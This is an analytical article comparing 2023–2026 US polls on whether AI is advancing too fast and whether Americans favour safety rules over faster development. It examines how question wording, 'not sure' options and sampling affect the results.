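Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a survey, taken from 18 to 24 January 2024, that included both arguments and a middle position. Adults read one case for speeding AI up (better lives and richer economies) and one for slowing it down (safety risks and lost livelihoods), and placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). Of these adults, 47% chose a point on the slower side, 24% a point on the faster side and 29% the middle. Across the whole sample, 24% chose 7, 9% chose 6 and 14% chose 5. Those who chose 5 held the view mildly and might well have answered "around the same pace" in Public First's survey.

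The next table shows the cautious share of respondents, excluding those in the middle or without an answer. All figures are percentages.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Opposite answer | Cautious share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33 | 11 | 75 |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47 | 24 | 66 |
| AIMS pace question, May–July 2023 | 49 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Data for Progress, 2023 | 56 | 35 | 62 |
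| AIPI direction question, July 2023 | 72 | 12 | 86 |
| Ipsos, 2023 | 75 | 21 | 78 |

Public First and AIMS found two of the three smallest shares in favor of slowing AI development, but also the two smallest in favor of speeding it up. In both surveys, about half of respondents were satisfied with the pace of AI in 2023 or had no view on it.

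## Pew, Economist/YouGov and Fox News on whether AI is moving too fast, 2026

In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center, Fox News and the *Economist* (with YouGov) all asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast. Between about 60% and 71% said it was, compared with 49% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. No more than 6% in any of the polls thought it was moving too slowly. Not all the pollsters let people say they weren't sure, which explains most of the difference between Pew's figure and YouGov's highest one.

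### Pew's question of February 2026

From 17 to 23 February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered four answers. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 63% chose "Too quickly", 19% "At about the right pace" and 2% "Too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

Pew Research Center listed "Too quickly" first for some respondents and "Too slowly" first for others, so any tendency to pick the first answer should largely cancel out. "At about the right pace" always came third. "Not sure" appeared on the screen below a blank line, and interviewers read it aloud to telephone respondents. Unlike many of AIPI's questions, Pew's gave no reasons for wanting AI to move faster or slower.

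Pew recruits its panel at random, and 87% of the 5,854 members it invited to this survey took part. The response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts the people who never joined the panel or later left it. Nobody knows whether the other 97% or so of the people originally selected see the speed of AI differently from respondents of the same age and education.

The published margin of sampling error is 1.6 points, which makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people. Pew Research Center's write-up slightly exaggerates the 63% by rounding it up to "roughly two-thirds", since two-thirds would be 67%, which is outside the margin.

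Pew had probably not asked the pace question before February 2026. When it repeats a question, it prints the earlier results next to the new ones, but it lists only the February result for this one. For example, it does give earlier results for the share of adults who have heard "a lot" about AI, which was 26% in December 2022 and 48% in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults about AI again in June, with questions on subjects such as concern about AI and jobs.

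The closest earlier question is from the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. Like Pew's, it had a middle option and a "not sure" option, and 19% chose "not sure", slightly more than in Pew's survey. The share answering "too fast" rose from 49% in the 2023 survey to 63% in Pew's, and the share choosing the middle option fell from 30% to 19%. Among people with an opinion, "too fast" rose from 60% to 75%.

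Worry about the speed of AI seems to have really increased, and by much more than AP-NORC's September figures indicate, which give only 64% on the same basis. Part of the 15 points may still come from wording. The middle answer in 2023 was that the pace was "fine", and people who haven't thought much about it can choose that more easily than "at about the right pace".

### Two Economist/YouGov questions three weeks apart

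The *Economist* and YouGov asked about the pace of AI twice in three weeks, with different wording. They interviewed 1,549 adult citizens for the first poll (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and 1,604 for the second.

| | 9–11 May | 29 May–1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" |
| Too fast | "It's moving too fast": 71% | "Too quickly": 65% |
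| Middle option | "It's moving at the right pace": 27% | "About the right pace": 22% |
| Too slow | "It's moving too slowly": 2% | "Too slowly": 1% |
| Don't know | Not offered | 12% |

The drop from 71% to 65% is slightly larger than the 5 points or so that chance would allow, given a margin of error of 3.5 points in each poll, but it doesn't show that worry eased. Only the second question let people say that they didn't know, and 12% did. Among the rest, 74% said too quickly, 25% about right and 1% too slowly, so the share who found AI too fast was 3 points higher than in early May. In its article on the second poll, YouGov calls the earlier question "similar" and doesn't describe the difference as a fall.

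The two polls also give a rough idea of which answers undecided people choose when a pollster doesn't offer "don't know". When it was offered, "too fast" lost 6 points, the middle option 5 and "too slow" 1. The middle option lost nearly a fifth of its support, while "too fast" lost about a twelfth. Some of the 27% who said the pace was right in early May may therefore have had no real view of it. This is only suggestive, because different people answered each poll and a few points of each change could be due to chance.

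Two other changes in wording could have affected how many people chose the middle option. The second question mentioned only the extremes, "too quickly or too slowly", so people had to find the middle answer in the list, which might have discouraged them from choosing it. The change from "the right pace" to "about the right pace" should have had the opposite effect, because the looser description suits more people. Among those with an opinion, 27% chose the middle option in the first poll and 25% in the second, so the changes either had little effect or offset each other.

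The second YouGov question is worded almost exactly like Pew's, and both pollsters let people say they were unsure. The results are also very close. In Pew's poll, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. YouGov's figures were 65%, 22%, 1% and 12%. The margin of error on the difference between the two "too quickly" figures is nearly 4 points, so the 2-point gap could be due to sampling error.

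The Pew and YouGov results are some of the best evidence that the majority isn't a product of one kind of sample, because Pew used a probability panel and YouGov an opt-in panel. If people on opt-in panels are more at ease with technology, YouGov should have found less worry than Pew, but it didn't. However, worry could have grown between February and June by just enough to hide a difference between the panels.

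YouGov's figures are much less precise than Pew's. If YouGov's published margin of error is right, each of its two samples is about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people.

### Fox News and the use of AI

Fox News polled 1,005 registered voters from 23 to 26 January. Six in 10 thought the *use* of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 thought it was moving at the right pace, and 6% thought it was moving too slowly (Fox News, 2026).

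People can have different opinions about the use of AI and its development. A teacher whose school has just bought an AI marking system may think that the use of AI is spreading too fast but have no opinion about how quickly companies should build more powerful models. Someone else can worry about research on very powerful AI and still want their doctor's office to adopt existing tools. Slowing development also wouldn't necessarily slow use, because businesses could keep introducing current models for years.

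People can easily lose this distinction when they retell the result. *To AI or Not To AI?*, a RealClearPolling article (Bevan, 2026), correctly reports that the question was about use, but introduces the poll as a sign of anxiety about the "progress" of AI.

Fox's shares are also only approximate. "6 in 10", "3 in 10" and 6% add up to about 96%, which would leave 4% without an answer. Bevan puts the middle option at one in three, which fits better with the rest of the poll. In its full results, Fox News prints "Don't know" in parentheses, as it does with answers that interviewers don't read out. When the same poll asked whether President Trump was spending too much, too little or about the right amount of time on three issues, no more than 1% said they didn't know. If voters were as ready to answer the AI question, the true shares may be closer to 62% too quickly and 32% about right.

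Fox's majority is therefore smaller than the others. Among people with an opinion, about 62% of Fox's voters chose "too quickly", compared with 75% in Pew's survey less than a month later. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so little time. Fox's restriction to registered voters doesn't explain the gap well either, because voters are older than adults in general, and Fox found that people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to find the use of AI too fast.

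The word "use" is a plausible reason, since people see the useful side of AI when they use it. But Fox's respondents were also less wary on a question about regulation rather than speed. In Fox's poll, 36% had at least some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly and 63% lacked it. In Pew's, 25% had at least some confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively and 67% had little or none. The answer scales may differ, but the gap suggests that something else about the Fox poll also matters. For instance, about three quarters of Fox's respondents spoke to a live interviewer, while nearly all of Pew's answered on a screen.

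Fox gives its margin of error as 3 points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample of 1,005 people. The figure seems to leave out the extra uncertainty from weighting, so the real margin is probably a little larger. Even that larger margin is too small to explain the whole gap between Fox and Pew.

Fox describes voters' lack of faith in regulation as largely unchanged since 2023, but it gives no earlier figure for the share who think the use of AI is moving too fast. Its other AI questions from those months measure different things, so they cannot show whether that share has changed. In November 2025 Fox asked whether AI was good or bad. Balara (2025) reports in *How do voters feel about AI?* that 50% thought it was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society in general. Balara also reports that in December about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach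 to a rapid one. In April 2026 Fox asked whether AI helps or hurts.

### What happens to the people who aren't sure

The table gives each result twice, first for the whole sample and then for people with an opinion. All figures are percentages, and those for Fox are approximate.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast / right / slow among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
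| Fox News, January | 60 | 30 | 6 | Up to 4, not read out | 62 / 31 / 6 |
| Pew, February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 / 23 / 2 |
| *Economist*/YouGov, early May | 71 | 27 | 2 | Not offered | 71 / 27 / 2 |
| *Economist*/YouGov, late May | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 / 25 / 1 |

The early May poll has the highest "too fast" share in the second column, but it ranks below both Pew and the late May poll in the last column. The apparent rise from 63% in February to 71% in early May is therefore not evidence that opinion changed.

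Excluding respondents who answered "not sure" assumes that they would have split like everyone else if they had to choose, which may not be true. If Pew had not offered "not sure" and all 16% had picked the middle option, "too quickly" would have stayed at 63%. If they had all picked "too quickly", it would have reached 79%.

The two YouGov polls offer a better guess than either extreme. If Pew's unsure respondents had split the way YouGov's seem to have, half would have chosen "too quickly", five twelfths the middle option and the rest "too slowly". Pew's result would then have been 71% too quickly, 26% about right and 3% too slowly, almost the same as YouGov's in early May. The method is too rough to expect such a close match, but the result supports the view that the two pollsters measured the same opinion and recorded it differently.

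In Pew's survey, 7% were not sure how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI, and 6% were not sure about companies. More than twice as many were unsure about the pace of AI, so many of them did have an opinion on the other two questions. This makes sense because judging the pace requires some idea of how quickly AI is improving and how quickly it ought to improve, while trust in the government or in companies is a more familiar subject.

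People rarely skip a survey question just because it has no "not sure" option. When Pew asked how much they had heard about AI without offering that option, fewer than half a percent left the question blank. The size of the unsure group therefore depends largely on whether the pollster offers "not sure" as an answer. When it isn't offered, some people guess, so the additional answers don't show that opinions are stronger.

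### Too fast but not necessarily bad

Many people who think AI is advancing too quickly don't expect it to do more harm than good. When Pew asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% of adults expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally positive and negative. Later in the survey, 63% of the same respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 23% of adults (63 minus 40) held that view without expecting a negative impact.

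YouGov's polls show the same pattern. In early May, 51% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% were optimistic, so at least 20% thought AI was advancing too fast without being pessimistic about its impact. In late May, 65% agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 65% thought it was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% must have held both views. YouGov adapted the statement about new ways of doing things from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without naming him.

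Fear of extinction can't explain most of the "too fast" answers either. The late May poll included a statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans). Of the sample, 22% agreed, half disagreed and 28% were not sure. At least 43% therefore thought AI was advancing too quickly without agreeing with the statement.

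In Fox's poll, one voter in five felt that AI had harmed them, a quarter felt that it had helped them, and 53% said it hadn't made much difference to their lives. At least 40% of voters therefore thought AI use was spreading too quickly without feeling that it had harmed them, so personal harm was not the main reason for this view.

These are minimum figures. The real overlaps are probably larger, since many people who expect harm from AI may be content with its pace or have no view of it. The figures don't show why people who expect benefits from AI still think it is moving too fast. Distrust of the government may be part of the reason, as at least 30% of Pew's respondents both thought AI was moving too fast and had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. These respondents might be satisfied with the current pace if AI were better regulated.

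### Too fast against too slow

The polls look most lopsided when only the "too fast" and "too slow" responses are compared. The ratio was 63 to 2, or about 32 to 1, in Pew's survey, higher in the YouGov polls, and much lower in Fox's.

| Poll | Too fast for each "too slow" | Range allowed by rounding | Too fast for each "about right" or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 10 | 9–11 | 1.7 |
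| Pew, February | 32 | 25–42 | 3.0 |
| *Economist*/YouGov, early May | 36 | 28–48 | 2.4 |
| *Economist*/YouGov, late May | 65 | 43–131 | 2.8 |

The ratio of "too fast" to "too slow" answers nearly doubled between the two YouGov polls, from 36 to 65, even though the share who said AI was moving too fast fell. The ratio depends almost entirely on the small "too slow" group. Because of rounding, a published 2% can mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and a published 1% anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is enough to triple the ratio. In the late May poll, 1% of the sample is about 16 people, so a few respondents could have moved the ratio by more than the difference between Pew and Fox.

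Fox's ratio of 10 to 1 differs from the rest by more than chance and rounding can explain, since 6% of voters chose "too slowly" compared with 2% in Pew's much larger sample. The word "use" may have contributed here too, because someone waiting for an employer or a hospital to introduce AI has a concrete reason to call it too slow. But it can't be the only possible reason, because AP-NORC asked about the development of AI in September, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 8% found it too slow, which gives a ratio of 8 to 1.

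The last column of the table gives a steadier measure, the ratio of people who say AI is moving too fast to those who say its pace is about right or too slow. This ratio ranges from 1.7 to 3. The late May poll no longer stands out by this measure, and Pew has the highest ratio.

Even if the ratio of "too fast" to "too slow" answers were stable, it would understate support for speeding up AI. In 2023, 2.5% of the Sentience Institute's respondents called the pace too slow, but 11% of Public First's wanted to accelerate development. Someone enthusiastic about AI can see that it is already moving quickly, call the pace about right, and still choose acceleration when a pollster offers it.

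## Gallup on keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly

In spring 2025, Gallup asked adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Pew and YouGov asked a year later whether AI was moving too fast, without mentioning what people might have to give up if it slowed down. In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Most Americans would apparently accept slower AI in exchange for safety rules, but far fewer may want AI to slow down.

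### The sample and the sponsor

Gallup ran the survey online from 25 April to 5 May 2025. Uchida (2025), in *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*, reports a sample of 3,128 US adults. They came from a probability panel, which Gallup recruits by picking telephone numbers and addresses at random. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points. Weighting makes the real margin somewhat larger, but sampling error can't explain a gap as wide as 80% to 9%.

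Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched in 2021. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes its purpose as recommending ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI changes national security, the economy and society. SCSP's president, Yll Bajraktari, told US senators that it continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. He also said he and Schmidt had modelled SCSP on a late-1950s project that helped shape American Cold War strategy.

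SCSP wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for slower AI. The survey is therefore a useful check on AIPI's polls, although question wording remains a problem.

### Slower AI as a drawback

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe the two options as follows.

| What the government should put first | Share | What respondents had to accept |
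|---|---|---|
| "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" | 80% | "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" |
| "developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible" | 9% | "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security" |
| Unsure | 11% | |

In the first option, slower development is a drawback of keeping the rules. A person who wants AI to slow down can choose it, but so can an engineer who wants faster progress and thinks it isn't worth a serious accident. So can someone who doubts that rules slow companies down at all, since "even if" leaves open whether the delay will happen. Gallup also didn't say how long the delay might be, and a person who would accept a few months might not accept ten years.

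People who liked both the current rules and the current speed had no option of their own. Most of them probably chose to keep the rules, because that was much closer to their view than cutting rules to go as fast as possible. In Public First's poll of March 2023, 33% wanted slower development and 39% wanted the current pace. If all of them had chosen Gallup's option of keeping the rules, the result would have been 72% for rules, 11% for speed and 16% unsure, which is not far from what Gallup found. Opinion may well have changed in the two years between the polls, but a result like Gallup's is possible even when only a third of the public wants a slowdown.

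The word "maintain" probably also raised support. Keeping a rule sounds less drastic than adding one, and a voter who opposes every new AI law could still want to keep existing ones. It's unclear which rules people had in mind. The United States had no general federal law on AI in spring 2025, and Vigers and Lall say that the poll did not explore which rules Americans wanted to keep. Some respondents may have been thinking of privacy laws and others of tests for dangerous models.

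Gallup also asked about AI safety and data security together, though they are different concerns. Someone worried only about thieves getting their medical records or bank details would choose the rules, and so would someone worried only about companies losing control of powerful AI systems. The result therefore doesn't show how large the majority would have been for AI safety rules alone.

### How much of the 80% is support for rules

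Vigers and Lall report that 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Since at most 3% did not, most of the 9% who put speed first must have accepted some regulation.

Since 97% of the sample agreed that AI should have rules and 80% chose to keep them even if AI develops more slowly, at least 77% did both (80 + 97 − 100). Almost all of the 80% could therefore have made that choice because they wanted rules. Gallup's figures don't set a minimum for the share who wanted slower AI.

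The 17-point difference between 97% and 80% is only a rough guide to how many people hesitate when rules would slow AI development, because the 97% is about whether there should be rules and the 80% is about whether the government should keep them. Among people who didn't choose the rules, more were unsure than favoured speed.

AIPI's choice between mandatory standards and no regulation offers another test, because its description of the options didn't mention slower AI. If many people disliked the idea of slower development, Gallup's respondents should have favoured rules less than AIPI's did. The table compares the two groups' answers in per cent.

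| Poll | Rules or standards | Alternative | Unsure | Rules' share among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January 2025 | 73 | 7 | 20 | 91 |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 80 | 9 | 11 | 90 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 78 | 8 | 14 | 91 |

Among people who picked a side, support was nearly the same whether or not the pollster mentioned slower AI. Perhaps people didn't mind the delay, or perhaps they noticed the words "rules" and "safety" and gave little thought to the rest. The two polls also offered different alternatives. AIPI's was no regulation, which sounds more extreme than Gallup's "reducing rules". But Gallup's also included development "as quickly as possible", which may have put off people who would have been happy with lighter rules and a moderate speed.

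Support for the AIPI proposals that came with a warning about slower AI ranged from 59% to 71%. These results are a better guide to how a real bill might fare, because respondents judged a specific policy and, in most cases, also read other arguments against it.

### Who should write the rules and test the systems

Gallup's respondents agreed much less about who should make the rules. Just over half (54%) chose the government, 53% wanted companies to create a shared set of rules, and 16% would let each company write its own. The shares add up to 123%, so people could choose more than one answer.

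The 80% doesn't measure support for government regulation of AI companies, because at least 26% of the sample (80 minus 54) wanted the government to maintain rules for AI but did not say that it should create rules for the companies that develop it. Some of these people may have wanted the government to enforce rules that the industry had written. Others may have been thinking of data protection, or may have preferred the option with "safety" in it.

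Testing was more popular than government rule-making. In the survey, 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. Outside testing could delay a release if a company has to wait for the results or fix what the testers find. But the question was about who should test, so people who favored independent testing did not necessarily want later releases.

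Other answers in the survey suggest that many people who chose the rules weren't trying to slow AI down. Uchida reports that 40% supported more government funding for AI research. At least 20% of the sample must therefore have supported both that funding and keeping the rules even if AI develops more slowly. Some of them may have wanted the money to go to safety research, but supporting more research funding would be odd for someone who wanted to slow AI down.

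Uchida also reports that 17% supported reducing regulation, while only 9% chose the fastest possible development with weaker rules on safety and data. So at least 8% of the sample supported less regulation but didn't choose it in that trade-off. The wording of the trade-off made deregulation look less popular than it was as a separate policy, although 17% is still a small minority.

### Trust in AI makes little difference

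Vigers and Lall connect the preference for rules with the public's low trust in AI. Only 31% of adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, while 60% distrusted it. Trust was 30% among those who chose the rules and 56% among those who chose speed.

So few people chose speed that this difference explains little of the overall result, even though it looks large. Since 30% of the 80% is 24% of the whole sample, about 24 of every 31 people who trusted AI (77%) still chose the rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. People who trusted AI were more likely to choose speed (about 16%, compared with 6% of the others). These figures come from rounded percentages and could be off by several points.

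Support for rules might therefore fall very little if trust in AI rose. However, Gallup's question about trust covered only fairness and bias, not safety.

### Keeping the rules and staying ahead

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway. At least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) both wanted the safety rules and thought it important to lead. The two views are compatible because the trade-off question mentioned slower development but not the possibility that another country might overtake the United States. Respondents could assume that the country would stay ahead while developing AI more slowly, although only 12% thought it was moving ahead at the time and 22% thought it was falling behind.

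Mentioning other countries can change people's answers. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. A similar 14-point shift on Gallup's trade-off question would still leave 66% in favour of keeping safety rules. The shift could well be smaller, because an enemy's weapons are a more direct threat than a rival's lead in AI.

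Another pollster, Change Research, did name the drawback when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters had also preferred stricter rules, even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally.

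"Stricter" is a stronger demand than Gallup's "maintain", and losing to China is a more worrying prospect than slower development. Majority support for rules seems to hold despite both differences, though a majority can be far smaller than 80%. In the March 2025 poll, a majority also supported slowing AI development in China. Voters can therefore want a rival country to slow its AI development for competitive reasons.

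### The June 2026 survey

Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults online in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises the results on AI use, knowledge, trust, training and the economy, but not on the choice between rules and speed. None of the articles listed on Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page in late November 2026 describes a repeat of the question either, so neither source has a later figure to compare with the 80%. Gallup may have asked the question again without featuring the answer.

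The results that Gallup did feature are a poor substitute. The share who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% in 2025 to 68%, while trust remained low and changed little. People became less optimistic about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs. In a separate series with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Growing pessimism might have increased support for safety rules, but support was already so high that it had little room to grow.

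Gallup also found that seven in 10 Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Blocking data centres could slow AI development, but people may object to one nearby because of noise or electricity bills, without having a view on how quickly AI should improve.

Each survey had about 3,100 respondents, so repeating the question word for word could have detected a change of roughly 3 points from the original 80%. But even an identical question might have measured a slightly different opinion, because "maintain" refers to whatever rules exist when people answer. If lawmakers had added or removed rules in the meantime, respondents in 2026 would have been deciding whether to keep a different set.

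## Axios Harris, Fox News and Future of Life Institute questions on careful development

In three polls from 2025, between 73% and 80% of respondents favoured a careful approach by companies to developing AI. These shares are close to the 80% in Gallup's poll who chose keeping safety rules over speed, but the pollsters asked about different things. Harris described slow work that gets AI right, the Future of Life Institute combined slowness with heavy regulation, and Fox News asked about careful development without mentioning slowness. The table gives the results in per cent, along with those of a related Fox question from 2026.

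| Poll | Sample | For care | Other side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 8–10 May 2025 | 2,123 adults | 77 | 23 | None reported |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 73 | 12 | About 15 |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 80 | 19 | Less than 0.5 |

### "Get it right the first time"

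Axios (2025) reports that 77% of adults in an online Harris survey preferred slow AI development that would "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly and accepted some mistakes. Most people in every generation chose the slow option, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers. Axios does not report a "not sure" share. The question was part of the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations. After collecting the ratings, Harris asks a separate group of adults about brands and politics, and it included the AI question at that stage.

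This is the most direct of the three questions about slower development, because both options mention speed and both have a drawback. But "get it right" also suggests quality. Someone tired of chatbots that invent facts could choose the slow option hoping for a better product, without thinking that AI is dangerous or that the whole field should slow down. Many respondents may have had products in mind, since the survey was about companies and brands.

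Harris also tied slowness to getting AI right and speed to mistakes. Some engineers would say companies get AI right by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but a respondent who agreed with them had to accept "mistakes" to choose speed.

AURN News covered this poll in an article titled *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, but Harris hadn't asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. When Pew and YouGov did ask in 2026, between 63% and 71% of respondents said it was.

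Harris doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the question. It surveyed 2,028 adults in April 2026 and 2,148 in May (Axios, 2026), enough to detect a change of about 4 points from the original 77%. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports AI results on other subjects, such as whether people's opinion of AI had improved and whether they expected it to harm their careers. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) covers the same subjects. In a separate commentary, The Harris Poll writes that the public "is not asking technology companies to stop innovating". This is compatible with the 77%, because choosing slow development doesn't mean asking for a stop.

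### "Careful" development and the lead over China

Fox News (2025) asked voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. More chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" than "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". Fox rotated the order of the two answers, and interviewers didn't read out "don't know".

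Neither answer contains the word "slow". Careful development may well take longer, but a company can be more careful without delaying its model's release, for example by hiring extra testers. Balara, reporting the poll for Fox, nevertheless wrote that voters say "go slow". The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) then repeated Fox's headline in a memo on AI polls, so lawmakers who read the memo may think 80% of voters asked for slower AI.

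In another Fox News poll six weeks later, 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. If opinion hadn't changed since the earlier poll, in which 80% wanted careful development, at least a fifth of voters wanted careful development without thinking that AI use was moving too quickly.

In the December poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, which ranked eighth of ten issues, far behind prices and healthcare. At least 17% of voters therefore chose careful development without that level of concern.

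Voters who chose "careful" development also did not necessarily want government rules. Just before the question about priorities, Fox asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, and 28% chose the tech industry while another 11% said nobody should regulate it. Only 20% of voters did not choose careful development, so at least 19% (28 + 11 − 20) chose it without naming Congress, the president or the states as the regulator they trusted most.

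Fox's options also differ in a way that has little to do with speed. The careful option is about effects inside the United States, while the rapid one is about the country's position in the world. A voter who wants policy to address domestic problems first could choose "careful" for that reason alone. Because Fox asked only about the *top* priority, the 80% can include people who also want to stay ahead of China.

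### "Slow, heavily regulated" development

The research firm Bryson Gillette recruited adults for the Future of Life Institute's survey by text message and through a panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the firm selected all of them at random and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which leaves out the effect of weighting.

The Future of Life Institute asked respondents to rate several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they did not have to choose between care and speed. The scale ran from strong support to strong opposition, and respondents could also answer "neither" or "not sure". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute puts opposition to strong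 regulation at 12%, which would leave about 15% neutral or unsure.

The phrase "slow, heavily regulated" combines two policies, so the 73% figure doesn't show which one people liked. The Future of Life Institute treats the figure as support for "robust regulation". About as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. The published summary of that option doesn't mention slowness, so regulation may have attracted more people than the slow pace did. But such testing could still take years, as it does for drugs.

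Because people rated each approach separately, they could also support approaches that conflict with each other. The three most popular were heavily regulated development, regulation like pharmaceuticals and regulation like software. The pause, at 64%, was not among them, so support for regulation like software must have been at least that high. At least 37% of adults (73 + 64 − 100) therefore supported both heavy regulation and regulation like software, which is usually much lighter. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

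The survey also asked about more powerful technology than the Harris and Fox polls did. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which could carry out original research or run a company's strategy without human guidance, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at nearly every mental task. Someone may want such systems to arrive slowly and still be happy with the current speed of ordinary AI products.

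Eighty-three percent of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so at least 56% held that view and also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The most widely accepted reason not to develop it was the risk that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways, which 64% considered a good reason.

### An immediate pause

Support for the pause was only 9 points lower than support for slow development, although stopping is a much bigger step than slowing down. The gap may be small partly because respondents rated each policy separately, so they could support a pause without giving up another policy. At least 37% supported both. They may have wanted companies to stop until AI was safe and then continue slowly, or they may have liked anything that sounded cautious.

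Another question in the survey was a stricter test because respondents could choose only one position. On expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% said that development should wait until it is proven controllable and safe, for a combined majority of 57%. For superhuman AI, the combined share was 64%. Support for the pause was also 64%, but that figure comes from a different question.

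At least 30% of adults (73 + 57 − 100) supported slow, heavily regulated development and also wanted expert-level AI delayed until it is proven safe, or never developed. They probably saw slow development as a second choice, or as what should follow a halt. The 73% therefore includes both people who want AI development to continue more slowly and people who, for now, don't want the most advanced kind developed at all.

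The Future of Life Institute also says that only 5% support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", counting only people who wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette also includes those who would leave it to normal business processes, and so counts 17% as accepting the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. Its broader category arguably describes the status quo better, and support for it was low but about three times as high as the institute's figure.

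### Safeguards against innovation, May 2026

Fox asked voters a related question about the purpose of AI regulation in May 2026 (Fox News, 2026). They could choose "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". Interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one, and almost all respondents chose one.

The 80% to 19% result is identical to December's, but the two majorities differed in age makeup. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. In December, younger voters were more likely than older voters to choose care. The matching results are therefore poor evidence that voters' opinions held steady for five months.

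Unlike the December question, this one presents slower innovation as a downside of caution, so the 80% is better evidence that voters would accept a delay, though it does not measure how many want one. "Public interests" can include jobs, privacy and children's safety, and "innovation" can include finding new uses for existing models as well as building more powerful ones.

Asking what *regulation* should prioritise probably also led more people to choose the cautious answer. Someone enthusiastic about AI might think that companies should innovate and regulators should protect the public, and could therefore choose protection without wanting companies to work more slowly.

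### Would anyone choose carelessness?

People had to accept mistakes to choose speed in the Harris poll, and more risk to the public to choose innovation in Fox's May poll. Few people will say they want something done badly, whatever they think of its speed. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses another AI poll, by Blue Rose Research, of "leading questions and false choices", while accepting that public anxiety about AI is real. The Harris question also presents a somewhat false choice, since companies could develop AI quickly and still make few mistakes.

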